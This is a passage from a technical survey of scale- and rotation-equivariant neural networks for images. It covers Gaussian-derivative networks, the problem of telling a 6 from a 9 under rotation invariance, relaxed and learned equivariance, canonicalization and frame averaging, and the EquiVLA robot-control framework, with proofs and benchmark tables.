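The exact result applies to the features, and the classifier's predictions may still differ between image sizes. Rahman and Yeh wanted predictions to be better on larger images, so they added a training penalty whenever a larger version of an image had a higher error than a smaller one. The exact result also holds only for ideal downsampling. Most software uses a softer filter because ideal downsampling can leave ripples near sharp edges. With a Gaussian blur as the filter, the equivariance error rose from zero to 0.05.

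### Networks built from Gaussian derivatives

Another design, from Lindeberg's group, measures brightness changes at many scales. In the latest version, described in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026), every filter is a weighted sum of derivatives of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network multiplies each derivative of order $n$ by $\sigma^n$. Doubling an image's size halves the slope at each point, but the matching filter has twice the $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ times the slope stays the same.

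The full network runs several copies with the same weights, each starting at a different $\sigma$, and pools their outputs. Perzanowski and Lindeberg prove that the result is exactly invariant to every scale factor if the image is continuous and the copies cover all values of $\sigma$ from zero to infinity. The argument against exact invariance doesn't apply here, because no two different images on a continuous plane shrink to the same one.

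A real network has a finite number of copies. The starting scales of successive copies differ by a factor of $\sqrt2$ or $\sqrt[4]{2}$ (about 1.19), so the equivariance proof covers only rescalings by whole powers of that factor. Perzanowski and Lindeberg add extra copies at both ends of the range to reduce the effects of truncating it. They trained on images of one size and tested over a fourfold range of sizes, using versions of three standard datasets and existing sets of traffic signs and aerial images. Accuracy held up well at the new sizes, and the most reliable pooling method was a smooth approximation to the maximum.

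Shaska (2026), in *Graded convolutional networks*, removes the scale from the derivatives without needing to know $\sigma$. Let $f_n$ stand for all the derivatives of order $n$ at one point. The network divides them by $\rho^n$, where

$$\rho=\Big(\sum_n\lVert f_n\rVert^{2/n}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Suppose the first and second derivatives have sizes 3 and 16. Then $\rho=\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and the network keeps $3/5=0.6$ and $16/25=0.64$. Doubling the size of the image reduces the derivatives to 1.5 and 4 at the matching scale. Now $\rho=2.5$, and the results are again 0.6 and 0.64.

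Shaska's network also handles the ends of the scale axis in a new way. It measures the centre and radius of the bright area in the image and pools over scales relative to that radius, so the pooling window moves with the object. The pooled features are invariant to rescaling by powers of two while the window stays within the network's twelve scales, and only approximately invariant outside that range. On handwritten digits, the network kept at least 92% accuracy over a fourfold range of sizes, while a version that scaled all derivatives alike lost up to 41 points.

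The method also helps with unknown blur, which changes the derivatives but not the nominal $\sigma$. With a blur of two pixels, the network classified 88.4% of digits correctly, compared with 66.2% for the same network with derivatives multiplied by $\sigma^n$. On sharp digits, the method was about one percentage point less accurate.

### Which rescalings each design covers

| Design | Rescalings covered | Where the symmetry is exact |
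|---|---|---|
| Worrall and Welling | shrinking by powers of 2 | layers, for continuous images and away from the end of the scale axis |
| Sangalli and colleagues, U-Net | shrinking by powers of 2 | approximate, because of enlarging and pooling over scales |
| SESN and DISCO | shrinking and enlarging by the ratios between filter sizes | continuous images, within the range of filter sizes |
| Rahman and Yeh | ideal downsampling to a chosen list of sizes | features, on the pixel grid |
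| Perzanowski and Lindeberg | every factor in theory, powers of the ratio between copies in practice | continuous images, with an unlimited range of scales |
| Shaska | shrinking and enlarging by powers of 2 | pooled features, while the pooling window fits the range of scales |

All of these proofs concern rescaling the whole picture by one factor. But when a camera moves back, new surroundings enter the frame, and nearby objects shrink by a larger factor than distant ones. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) addresses such local differences with a component that can be added to existing networks. In tests with six network designs on three datasets, the component made outputs more consistent under local rescaling. It also raised a pre-trained network's accuracy on unscaled ImageNet photographs.

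## When orientation carries meaning: telling a 6 from a 9

Changing the size of an object in a picture rarely changes its label, but turning it sometimes does. Some handwritten 6s look like 9s when upside down. If image $x$ shows such a 6, a classifier $f$ that is exactly invariant to half turns must satisfy $f(x)=f(T_{180}x)$, where $T_{180}$ turns the image upside down. It gives both images the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. More training cannot help, because the equation holds for any weights.

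*Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2021) isolated the problem in a toy task that used only the 6s from the MNIST digits, rotated by random angles. The correct label was "6" for rotations of at most 90 degrees in either direction and "9" otherwise. A rotation-invariant network scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, because each image and its copy rotated by 180 degrees have different correct labels. A mirror-invariant network scored the same at telling 6s from mirrored 6s.

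Real digits cause less trouble because, as Edixhoven's test showed, most handwritten 9s differ from upside-down 6s. The loss depends on how often one orbit contains two labels. If a shape is a 6 in 70% of cases and a 9 in 30%, an invariant classifier does best by always answering "6", which is wrong 30% of the time.

### Which symmetries hurt on upright digits

Weiler and Cesa also trained and tested their 57 designs on ordinary upright MNIST digits. The table shows some of the results. A reflection across a diagonal is the same as a mirror image followed by a quarter turn.

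| Network | Half turns | Diagonal reflections | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | 0.91% |
| $C_1$ (steerable filters, no rotations) | no | no | 0.82% |
| $C_3$ | no | no | 0.80% |
| $C_4$ | yes | no | 0.99% |
| $C_{16}$ | yes | no | 0.95% |
| $D_6$ | yes | no | 1.00% |
| $D_4$ | yes | yes | 1.69% |
| $D_{16}$ | yes | yes | 1.68% |
| $D_{16}$, pooling over orientations after every layer | yes | yes | 1.74% |

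Adding half turns to a network's symmetries increases its error only slightly. The error rises from 0.82% with no rotations ($C_1$) to 0.95% with 16 ($C_{16}$). The rotations in $C_3$ never turn a digit upside down, and its error is no higher than that of $C_1$. One $C_{16}$ network with a different mix of feature types had the lowest error of all 57 designs, 0.63%, which suggests that few test digits look exactly like a rotated digit of another class.

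The error jumps for $D_4$, $D_8$, $D_{12}$, $D_{16}$ and $D_{20}$, which all contain diagonal reflections. Weiler and Cesa point out that such a reflection can make a 4 look like a 7. The error here depends more on which transformations a group contains than on how many. $D_6$ has 12 members and $D_4$ only eight, but $D_6$ has no diagonal reflections and its error is much lower.

### Why invariance up to 30 degrees cannot stop there

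A designer might ask for less, namely a network whose answer stays the same for turns of up to 30 degrees but may change at 180. That would allow for sloppy handwriting and still separate 6s from 9s. But exact invariance of this kind is impossible if it has to hold for every image. Six turns of 30 degrees make a half turn, so

$$f(x)=f(T_{30}x)=f(T_{30}T_{30}x)=\dots=f(T_{180}x).$$

The guarantee covers every image, so the second step can apply it to $T_{30}x$. A smaller range only makes the chain longer. With a limit of one degree, it takes 180 steps to get from the 6 to the 9. On a pixel grid, each step also blurs the digit, but a useful classifier should still classify the blurred 9 at the end of the chain as a 9.

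The same reasoning works for any set of transformations. Exact invariance to all of them, for every image, implies invariance to everything that one can build by composing them. The results depend on the starting set:

- A turn by 40 degrees leads back to the start after nine steps. It generates the group $C_9$, which has no half turn, so the network can still separate 6s from 9s.
- A turn by one radian (about 57.3 degrees) never leads back exactly to the start, and its multiples come as close as we like to every angle. A classifier whose scores change continuously with the image would have to be invariant to all rotations.
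- In three dimensions, a quarter turn about one axis and a 60-degree turn about another are enough to approximate every rotation, as Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) show in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*.

A network that is only approximately invariant to rotation can still tell a 6 from a 9. Suppose a turn of up to 30 degrees can change the probability of "6" by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the image. A half turn is six 30-degree turns, so it can change the probability by at most $6\varepsilon$. For the probability to fall from 0.95 to 0.05 as a 6 is turned into a 9, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.15, so at least one of those 30-degree turns must change the probability noticeably.

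The chain of small rotations from 6 to 9 breaks if the guarantee covers only some images. On the toy task, the network that Romero and Lohit designed learned to classify the digit as a 6 between −90 and 90 degrees and as a 9 at all other angles. An upright 6 can therefore turn 90 degrees either way without changing the classification, but a 6 already at 80 degrees can turn only 10 degrees further. A guarantee of invariance to rotations of up to 30 degrees either way holds for two thirds of all starting orientations and fails for the rest. A guarantee over a limited range must therefore specify which images it covers, as certificates for single images do.

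### Reducing the group with depth

A designer can keep an exact guarantee by choosing a smaller group. Weiler and Cesa switch to one partway through the network, a method they call group restriction. Small patterns such as edges occur in every orientation, so the early layers use a large group $G$. Whole digits are usually upright, so from a chosen depth onwards the filters have to satisfy the kernel constraint only for a smaller group $H$ inside $G$. This changes only the rule for sharing weights and leaves the feature maps as they are.

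Suppose again that a quarter turn changes a filter's four responses from (4, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 1, 0). If the next layer has no rotation symmetry, it can weight the first entry by 1, the second by −2 and the others by 0. It then outputs 2 for the original image and −8 for the turned one, so the network can tell them apart.

Weiler and Cesa restricted the group after different numbers of layers. The first two error columns are for upright digits. The last is for rotated digits, where the restriction removed only the reflections and left the network's 16 rotations.

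| Layers before the restriction | $D_{16}$, then none | $C_{16}$, then none | $D_{16}$, then $C_{16}$ (rotated digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82% | 0.82% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.80% | 0.86% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 5 | 0.68% | 0.75% | 0.78% |
| no restriction | 1.68% | 0.95% | 1.65% |

Restricting the symmetry group late in the network works best on upright digits. The network that stayed $D_{16}$-equivariant for five layers had a lower error than one with no equivariance to rotations or reflections, and less than half the error of the fully invariant one.

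The method also helped on photographs. Weiler and Cesa converted a network with three blocks of layers, which had an error of 3.87% on CIFAR-10 before the change. Using $D_8$ in the first block, $D_4$ in the second and only left-right mirroring in the third reduced the error to 3.13%. Keeping $D_4$ in the third block reduced it to 2.91%, although the photographs are mostly upright. On STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 for training, a similar design with only mirroring in the last block reduced the error from 12.74% to 9.80%.

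If the last layers of a network restricted to $H$ pool over $H$, its answer is invariant to $H$ for every image and any weights. On a pixel grid, a network restricted to $C_{16}$ is exactly invariant only to quarter turns, and only if its subsampling layers suit the image width. Otherwise, training can use the mismatch to recover the orientation. If the restriction leaves no rotations or reflections, the network has no guarantee for either.

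Hölzl and colleagues measured how much orientation information helps a classifier. They took the version of their ConvNeXt that gives the classifier separate weights for each orientation channel and, after training, replaced the four blocks of weights with their average, which makes the classifier invariant. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.19 percentage points in networks trained from scratch and 4.90 points in networks pre-trained on ImageNet. This test overstates the accuracy lost to invariance, because the classifier was not retrained after the averaging. Networks trained from scratch to be invariant lost only about half as much.

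### Learning which orientations to keep

Group restriction leaves the choice of group and depth to the designer. Romero and Lohit's networks instead learn this choice in each layer during training. Their group convolution samples orientations at random between $-\theta$ and $\theta$ and computes responses only for those, and training adjusts $\theta$. The layer covers the whole circle at $\theta=180$ degrees and keeps a single orientation at $\theta=0$. Training also adjusts the probability that the layer includes the mirrored copy.

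Limiting the layer to orientations between $-\theta$ and $\theta$ weakens the symmetry. If $\theta=60$ degrees and the image turns by 30, the response at each orientation moves 30 degrees along the list. Responses that were between 30 and 60 degrees leave the range, and responses that the layer never computed for the original image enter at the other end. A quarter of the list is new, so pooling over it can give a different result. After a half turn, the whole list is new. Romero and Lohit note that such a layer is exactly equivariant only if the orientations it keeps form a group, and a range such as 60 degrees either way does not form one.

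The network reached 100% accuracy on the toy task. With 16 sampled orientations, learning the range raised accuracy from 86.59% to 89.11% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.55% to 57.31% on CIFAR-100. On rotated digits, where full symmetry suits the task, accuracy barely changed, at 99.18% compared with 99.24% without learning the range.

In a deeper network with 13 layers and eight sampled orientations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose less, from 90.55% with full equivariance to 91.99%. An ordinary network of the same type reached 91.21%, so almost half of that gain only recovered accuracy lost through full equivariance.

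A network loses its guarantee for all rotations if even one layer covers less than the full circle of orientations. Some trained networks narrowed the range halfway through and then widened it again, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, because the later layers receive features that have already changed. Even a network that covers the full circle in every layer is equivariant only on average, because it samples its orientations at random. But computing fewer orientations reduced running time and memory use by a factor of up to 2.5 on the CIFAR datasets.

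### Filters that depend on the absolute orientation

Van der Ouderaa, Romero and van der Wilk (2022), in *Relaxing Equivariance Constraints with Non-stationary Continuous Filters*, keep all the orientations but allow the filter to differ between them. In an ordinary group convolution, the weight that connects an incoming orientation or position $v$ to an outgoing one $u$ depends only on their relation, $v^{-1}u$. They let it depend on $v$ as well:

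$$h(u)=\int k(v^{-1}u,\,v)\,f(v)\,dv.$$

A small network computes the weight $k$ from sines and cosines of $\omega' v$, where $\omega'$ is a frequency. If $\omega'=0$, the cosines are always 1 and the sines always 0, so the weight cannot depend on $v$ and the layer is exactly equivariant. Larger frequencies let the filter change faster from one orientation to the next. The same method can make a filter behave differently at the top and bottom of a picture.

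Van der Ouderaa and colleagues compared this method with full rotation symmetry and with the learned ranges of Romero and Lohit. The table lists test accuracies for networks that all use eight sampled orientations.

| Rotation symmetry | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.16% | 87.48% | 46.43% | 54.07% |
| Learned range | 84.82% | 87.37% | 51.04% | 58.22% |
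| Filter depends on $v$ | 86.39% | 88.38% | 54.68% | 60.83% |

A little relaxation raised accuracy, but too much relaxation reduced the benefit. For the table, $\omega'$ was chosen by trying several values on held-out images. Learning $\omega'$ during training, with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\omega'\rVert^2$ that favours symmetry, also worked. The best penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 without augmentation to 57.11%.

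Positions and rotations have separate frequencies, so a designer can relax one symmetry and leave the other intact. The networks in the table lost their rotation guarantee but kept their symmetry under shifts. A symmetry is guaranteed only if its frequency is exactly zero. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as $\omega'$ approaches zero, so training may stop at a small nonzero value.

### A penalised path around the symmetry

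Another remedy is to add an unconstrained layer beside each equivariant one and make it expensive to use. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, replace the weights of each layer with a sum $A+B$, where $A$ is equivariant and $B$ is free. Training then minimises the usual error plus

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\frac{\lVert B\rVert^2}{2\sigma_b^2}.$$

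In their physics experiments, $\sigma_a^2$ was 100,000 and $\sigma_b^2$ was 1, so the penalty on a weight of a given size was 100,000 times as large in $B$ as in $A$. Training therefore favors using $B$ only for what $A$ cannot fit.

In the main experiments, the networks predicted physical quantities, such as the motion of a double pendulum. The combined network was about as accurate as an equivariant one when the symmetry was exact, and did as well as an unconstrained one when the designers deliberately built in the wrong symmetry. It was more accurate than both when wind slightly disturbed the pendulum's symmetry.

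Their image experiment tested shifts instead of rotations. With a convolution as $A$ and a fully connected layer as $B$, the error on CIFAR-10 was 12.62%, compared with 12.03% for convolutions alone and 37.61% for fully connected layers alone. The penalty therefore preserved most of the benefit of convolution, but the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle 6s and 9s.

There is no exact guarantee unless $B$ itself happens to be equivariant, but the size of $B$ limits the error. In a single layer, the contributions of $A$ cancel, which leaves

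$$(A+B)T_gx-T'_g(A+B)x=BT_gx-T'_gBx.$$

Quarter turns only reorder the values, so they don't change the length of $x$ or $Bx$. The error is therefore at most $2\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert B\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $B$ can stretch an input. Deleting $B$ after training would restore the guarantee, but an invariant network would then confuse the 6 and the 9 again.

### Fitting the symmetry to the data

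All these methods need some way to decide how much symmetry to keep. The obvious guide is the symmetry of the data, which Hölzl and colleagues measured by training a second classifier to distinguish original images from randomly rotated ones. It scored 50.2% on the tissue patches of PatchCamelyon, so their orientation carries almost no information. On photographs of aircraft it scored 87.6%, which is about as high as possible because a quarter of the "rotated" images were rotated by 0 degrees.

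The scores did not predict where built-in equivariance would help, since it helped far more on the aircraft photographs than on the tissue patches. A designer who relied on the scores would have removed equivariance where it was most useful.

Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues instead let each layer adjust its symmetry during training. A layer is the sum of a weighted equivariant part and one or more free parts, each weighted by $\alpha$. The method also learns a test function of the layer's input and the correct answer, and compares its value on the original pair with its average over transformed pairs. If the data are fully symmetric, the two values agree on average and $\alpha$ tends to zero. If not, $\alpha$ can settle at a value no larger than a limit set by the data's distance from symmetry. The comparison uses only a few transformations that generate the group because, by the chaining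 argument applied to data, a dataset unchanged by each generator is unchanged by the whole group.

On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes stored as sets of points, a strictly equivariant network classified 68% of shapes correctly, whether they were aligned or randomly rotated. The adaptive version reached 90% on aligned shapes and 80% on rotated ones, and residual pathway priors reached 89% and 77%. The gain on rotated shapes suggests that strict constraints can also make training harder, even when the symmetry is right. The theorem describes the limit of training on a data distribution. After a finite training run, $\alpha$ may be small but not zero, so the theorem gives no exact guarantee for an individual image.

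If the equivariance constraint causes difficulty only during training, it can be relaxed then and restored afterwards. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) relaxes it by adding information about position, and uses a strictly equivariant network for the final predictions. This matched or improved the results of five strictly equivariant designs, including the anti-aliased vision transformer of Michaeli and Soudry. The final network keeps the full guarantee, so the method does not help a rotation-invariant classifier tell a 6 from a 9.

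Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, object that earlier relaxed designs set no limit on the error. Their method removes the parts of a layer's weights that respond most strongly to small movements. On an ideal ring of pixels, a wave with $k$ cycles changes at the rate $k$ per radian of rotation, and the method keeps only waves whose rate is below a cutoff $b$. For an invariant layer and all rotations of the plane, the error is at most

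$$\pi b+\varepsilon$$

times the size of the weights and the size of the image, where $\varepsilon$ is the remainder of a linear approximation.

This bound is weak for large turns. If rotation preserves the size of the image, the error cannot exceed 2 on this scale, so for a half turn the bound is informative only when $b$ is below about 0.64. But the slowest wave that carries any direction has $k=1$, so the cutoff must be above 1 to include it. A half turn reverses this wave and can produce the full error of 2, while a 10-degree turn produces an error of at most 0.17 from the same wave.

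The method can therefore limit the effect of small turns on every image while allowing a different answer after a half turn. The limit applies to one layer, and later layers can amplify the error. Rahman and colleagues applied the method to pre-trained networks, and on ImageNet it improved accuracy and reduced the equivariance error.

The symmetry can differ from one image to the next. Tan and colleagues' image-translation network learns one set of transformations for a whole dataset, but in *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry*, Tan and colleagues choose a set for each photograph. An extra network predicts three numbers that describe a stretch $D$, and the main network uses the transformations $DAD^{-1}$, where $A$ is an ordinary rotation. These still form a group, because the $D^{-1}$ of one transformation cancels the $D$ of the next.

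The design removed noise and rain from photographs better than both ordinary networks and networks with a fixed group. The symmetry is exact only if the extra network predicts the same group for a photograph and all its transformed versions. The theory assumes that it does, but a trained network may predict slightly different stretchings for a photograph and a transformed version of it.

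## Rotating every input to a standard orientation

A designer can make an ordinary network invariant to rotation without changing its layers, by turning every image to a standard orientation before the network classifies it. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) calls this orbit mapping because it maps each orbit to one of its members. Many researchers call it canonicalization.

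Let $h(x)$ be the member that the program chooses from the orbit of $x$. The choice may depend on the orbit but not on which of its members arrives as the input. Since $x$ and $T_gx$ have the same orbit, $h(T_gx)=h(x)$, and therefore

$$f(h(T_gx))=f(h(x))$$

for any network $f$, trained or not. The proof also works for infinite orbits, such as all rotations of an image, provided that the program can find the chosen member without listing the others.

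### Turning the gradient upwards

For images, Gandikota and colleagues use the brightness gradient, an arrow at each point that points in the direction where the image brightens fastest. The program adds up the gradients along two circles around the centre and turns the image until the sum points straight up. Turning an image by $\theta$ turns all its gradients by $\theta$ and maps each circle onto itself, so the sum also turns by $\theta$.

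If the sum points 20 degrees above the horizontal, the program turns the image by 70 degrees. If someone has already turned the image by 30 degrees, the sum points 50 degrees above the horizontal, and the program turns the image by another 40. Either way, the image ends up turned 70 degrees from its original orientation.

On a pixel grid the two results differ slightly, because rotating an image by 30 and then 40 degrees resamples it twice, which does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 70. Interpolation also distorts the measured gradient. Gandikota and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images in one-degree steps and recorded the final orientation of each copy. The standard deviation of these orientations was below 4 degrees for over 44% of the images and below 10 degrees for over 78%. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee exact invariance to rotations of pixel images.

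Quarter turns can still be exact. If the first turn is by 90 degrees, it only rearranges the pixels, so turning the result back by 20 degrees gives the same values as turning the original by 70. This requires a gradient formula whose output turns with the image when the image is turned by 90 degrees. Subtracting the pixel on one side from the pixel on the other works, but subtracting a pixel from its neighbour does not.

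The rule aligns copies of one image, but not different images of the same kind of object. Two cars may end up at different angles, so the network still has to learn what cars look like in various orientations.

### Results at the worst angle

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with the images rotated in one-degree steps. "Quarter-turn pooling" means running the network on four rotated copies of each image and combining their features.

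| Method | Upright | Average over angles | Correct at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% |
| Ordinary network, orbit mapping | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% |
| Rotated training copies | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% |
| Rotated training copies, orbit mapping | 85.40% | 81.82% | 71.09% |
| Adversarial training | 69.32% | 68.54% | 50.21% |
| Network that learns to undo rotations | 84.39% | 80.30% | 64.08% |
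| Quarter-turn pooling | 93.56% | 66.46% | 20.22% |
| Quarter-turn pooling, orbit mapping | 91.94% | 88.77% | 76.26% |
| Quarter-turn pooling, rotated copies, orbit mapping | 90.47% | 87.92% | 80.07% |

Orbit mapping alone gives higher accuracy at the worst angle than augmentation or adversarial training. It lowers accuracy on upright photographs by about six points, probably in part because it discards the information that they were upright. On HAM10000, a set of skin images in which orientation has no meaning, accuracy on the original images fell only from 93.82% to 93.31%, while the share of images classified correctly at every angle rose from 82.52% to 87.96%.

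Orbit mapping also helped networks with built-in symmetry. A steerable network with four rotations, trained without rotated copies, classified 96.84% of handwritten digits correctly at every angle. Orbit mapping raised this to 98.31%. With 16 rotations and rotated training copies, it raised the share from 98.89% to 99.04%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the interpolation method used to rotate the test images. The ordinary network with orbit mapping classified 68.60% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly at every angle with bilinear interpolation, 74.49% with bicubic interpolation, which uses 16 neighbouring pixels instead of four, and only 34.57% with nearest-pixel interpolation. Training on images rotated by all three methods reduced this sensitivity. Adding orbit mapping only at test time to a network trained on rotated copies raised the share classified correctly at every angle from 44.71% to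 52.18%, but lowered accuracy on upright images from 85.54% to 79.26%, possibly because none of the training images had been interpolated twice.

Results on data without pixels confirm that resampling causes the loss of accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues classified 3D shapes stored as sets of points, after turning each shape so that its longest, middle and shortest directions lay along the coordinate axes. Accuracy was 75.36% on the original shapes, and it was the same when averaged over 256 rotations and when they counted only shapes classified correctly at every rotation. The same network trained on randomly rotated shapes instead scored 63.93%, 64.75% and 45.53% on these three measures.

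### Averaging over several orientations

Instead of choosing a standard orientation, a program can average the network's outputs over the image's whole orbit, as some pathology systems do at test time. For quarter turns, this requires running the network four times per image. The average is then exactly invariant, apart from rounding, whatever layers the network uses, so the guarantee holds for inputs 224 pixels wide as well as 225.

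Bao and Song (2019), in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Equivarification*, keep the four outputs as a list, which makes the network equivariant without adding any parameters. They trained the network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits turned by random multiples of 90 degrees. It classified both the digit and its rotation correctly for 96.8% of them, even though some digits, such as 0 and 8, look much the same upside down.

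Frame averaging lies between choosing one orientation and using them all. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, select a small set of transformations $\mathcal F(x)$, called a frame, for each input and compute

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal F(x)|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal F(x)}f(T_g^{-1}x).$$

The frame must turn with the input, so that $\mathcal F(T_ux)$ consists of the elements $ug$ for all $g$ in $\mathcal F(x)$. Each term in the average for the turned input is then $f(T_{ug}^{-1}T_ux)=f(T_g^{-1}x)$, which is also a term for the original input, so the average is exactly invariant.

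The example for sets of points again uses the directions in which the points spread most and least. These directions are lines without a front or back, so there are several equally good ways to line them up with the axes. If only rotations are allowed, there are two ways in the plane and four in space. Averaging over all of them avoids an arbitrary choice. The frame is undefined when two of the directions have exactly the same spread, as they do for the corners of a square.

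### When the chosen orientation jumps

Choosing an orientation can make a network very sensitive to small changes in a nearly symmetric image. Here are two images of a horizontal bar, in which no pixel differs by more than 0.01:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0.99&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.01&0\\1&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Take the gradient at the centre to be the right pixel minus the left one and the top pixel minus the bottom one. For $A$ this gives $(0.01, 0)$, which points right, so the program turns $A$ a quarter turn anticlockwise. For $B$ it gives $(0, 0.01)$, which already points up, so $B$ stays as it is. The network then receives

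$$h(A)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.99&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad h(B)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.01&0\\1&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One bar is now vertical and the other horizontal, and an ordinary network may classify them differently. The system is still invariant, because $A$ and $B$ lie on different orbits. A proof that the network itself tolerates small changes wouldn't help, because the change of 0.01 has grown to about 1 in each of four pixels before the image reaches the network.

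If the bar is perfectly even, the gradient is zero and the rule doesn't determine an orientation. Gandikota and colleagues note in their earlier paper on the method that a second criterion is then needed. The gradient is rarely exactly zero for real photographs, and they found that the selected orientation was fairly stable under a little random noise.

### Why a better rule cannot remove the jumps

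Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that such jumps are often unavoidable. They asked whether a method preserves continuity, meaning that whenever the network's output changes gradually with its input, the whole system's output does too.

Dym and colleagues' theorem on finite groups applies to quarter turns of any square image at least two pixels wide. They show that if a method averages over a frame $\mathcal F(x)$ and preserves continuity, the frame can't change while we gradually alter an image, as long as the image never becomes symmetric along the way. We can alter any image without symmetry into its own quarter turn like this, so $\mathcal F(T_{90}x)=\mathcal F(x)$. But the frame must also turn with the image, so adding 90 degrees to every rotation in $\mathcal F(x)$ must give the same set. Only the set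 of all four quarter turns has this property, so any method that uses fewer will produce a jump in the output for some networks.

When rotations by any angle are allowed, no finite frame preserves continuity on sets of two or more points in the plane. This proven result also applies to ideal images stored as waves on rings, because rotating such an image turns the coefficients of the one-cycle wave on two rings in the same way that a rotation turns two points.

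A weighted average over several orientations can be both continuous and exactly invariant to rotation. For a set of points in the plane, Dym and colleagues rotate the set once for each point, placing that point on the positive horizontal axis, and average the network's outputs. A small shift in a point near the centre can change its direction a lot, so the weight of its version falls smoothly to zero as the point approaches the centre. The method may need as many runs of the network as there are points.

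They tested weighting on a related problem, recognising digits stored as 100 points in random order. Sorting the points from left to right, an ordering that can also change abruptly, gave 85.6% accuracy. The better of two weighted methods reached 88.7% when it averaged over 25 randomly drawn orderings, but only 74.2% with one.

### Standard orientations for pretrained networks

Because these methods don't change the network, they suit large models that would be expensive to retrain. The standard orientation must be one that was common in the model's training data. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) points out that accuracy drops sharply if images are turned upside down relative to that data. Its method trains a small equivariant network to choose the orientation, and *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes the penalty that keeps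 the choices close to the orientations in the training data. The small network's symmetry limits the corrections it can make, so a network built on quarter turns can correct an image only in steps of 90 degrees, as *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) notes.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes FoCal, a program that requires no training. It generates rotated copies of an image and uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to score how typical each copy looks. The classifier then receives the most typical copy. With a fixed group of exact rotations, any score gives invariance as long as a single copy scores highest, because an image and its rotations under the group all produce the same candidates. The choice of score still affects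 accuracy.

With eight rotations, FoCal matched or beat the trained selectors on the datasets they were trained for, and beat them by up to 11 percentage points on ImageNet. But a small network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 72.1% on rotated images with FoCal and 72% with ordinary augmentation, which needs much less computation at run time. FoCal has to create and score every candidate, so its computation grows with the number of candidates.

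### EquiVLA

In the robot-control framework *EquiVLA*, the planned movement should turn with the scene on the table. A pretrained vision transformer with fixed weights processes eight rotated copies of the camera image. The program moves each patch's features back to the nearest original position and averages them across the copies. A second network of steerable layers, which is exactly equivariant to the eight rotations, converts the result into movements.

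The paper bounds the error of the whole system by

$$L\cdot\Delta\cdot B.$$

$L$ is the most that the action network can amplify a change in its visual input, $B$ is the largest size of the vision model's features, and $\Delta$ measures how badly the patch positions fail to compose. The guarantee is exact for quarter turns, where $\Delta=0$, but the bound is nearly useless for 45-degree turns. This is because a single misplaced patch makes $\Delta$ at least $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, while two feature maps of size at most $B$ can never differ by more than $2B$. The proof also assumes that rotations of the camera image compose exactly, which ignores interpolation error.

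The measured error, averaged over 500 observations and eight rotations, fell from 7.754 for the original model to 0.837 with only the action network replaced, and to 0.284 for the full system. On simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 78.1% to 91.0% and then to 92.6%. On a real robot, it rose from 54% to 72% over five tasks, but did not change for folding shorts, which hardly depends on orientation. One control step took 194 milliseconds instead of 64, and the action network accounted for 83 of the extra 130 milliseconds. The researchers had to train that network from scratch because steerable layers can't reuse ordinary weights.

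### What specialised layers still add

Averaging a model's outputs over the four quarter-turn rotations of an image gives the same guarantee for those rotations as a p4 network, and it works with any pretrained model. The reasons to use specialised layers instead must therefore be better accuracy, lower data requirements or less computation.

Averaging runs a network on four rotated copies of the whole image and combines only the final outputs. Group convolutions instead apply each learned filter in all four orientations within a single run, so they can recognise a horizontal edge beside a vertical one with one learned edge filter, whereas an averaged network has to learn two.

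This seems to improve accuracy. Quarter-turn pooling slightly lowered accuracy on upright CIFAR-10 images, from 93.98% to 93.56%, while the exact p4 networks of Edixhoven and colleagues beat ordinary ones on upright images in all five of their datasets. Hölzl and colleagues found that their invariant network, trained from scratch, beat an ordinary one by an average of about 5.3 points, and one trained on quarter-turned copies by 13.0 points. They didn't test an ordinary network with averaging, so part of the gain might come from invariance alone.

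*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) also found a gain over augmentation on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Even with the strongest augmentation, the ordinary network's accuracy varied between 85.00% and 86.50% over the four quarter turns, while the equivariant version's stayed between 88.44% and 88.58%. Averaging would remove the ordinary network's variation, but it would also have to raise accuracy by about two points to match the equivariant version.

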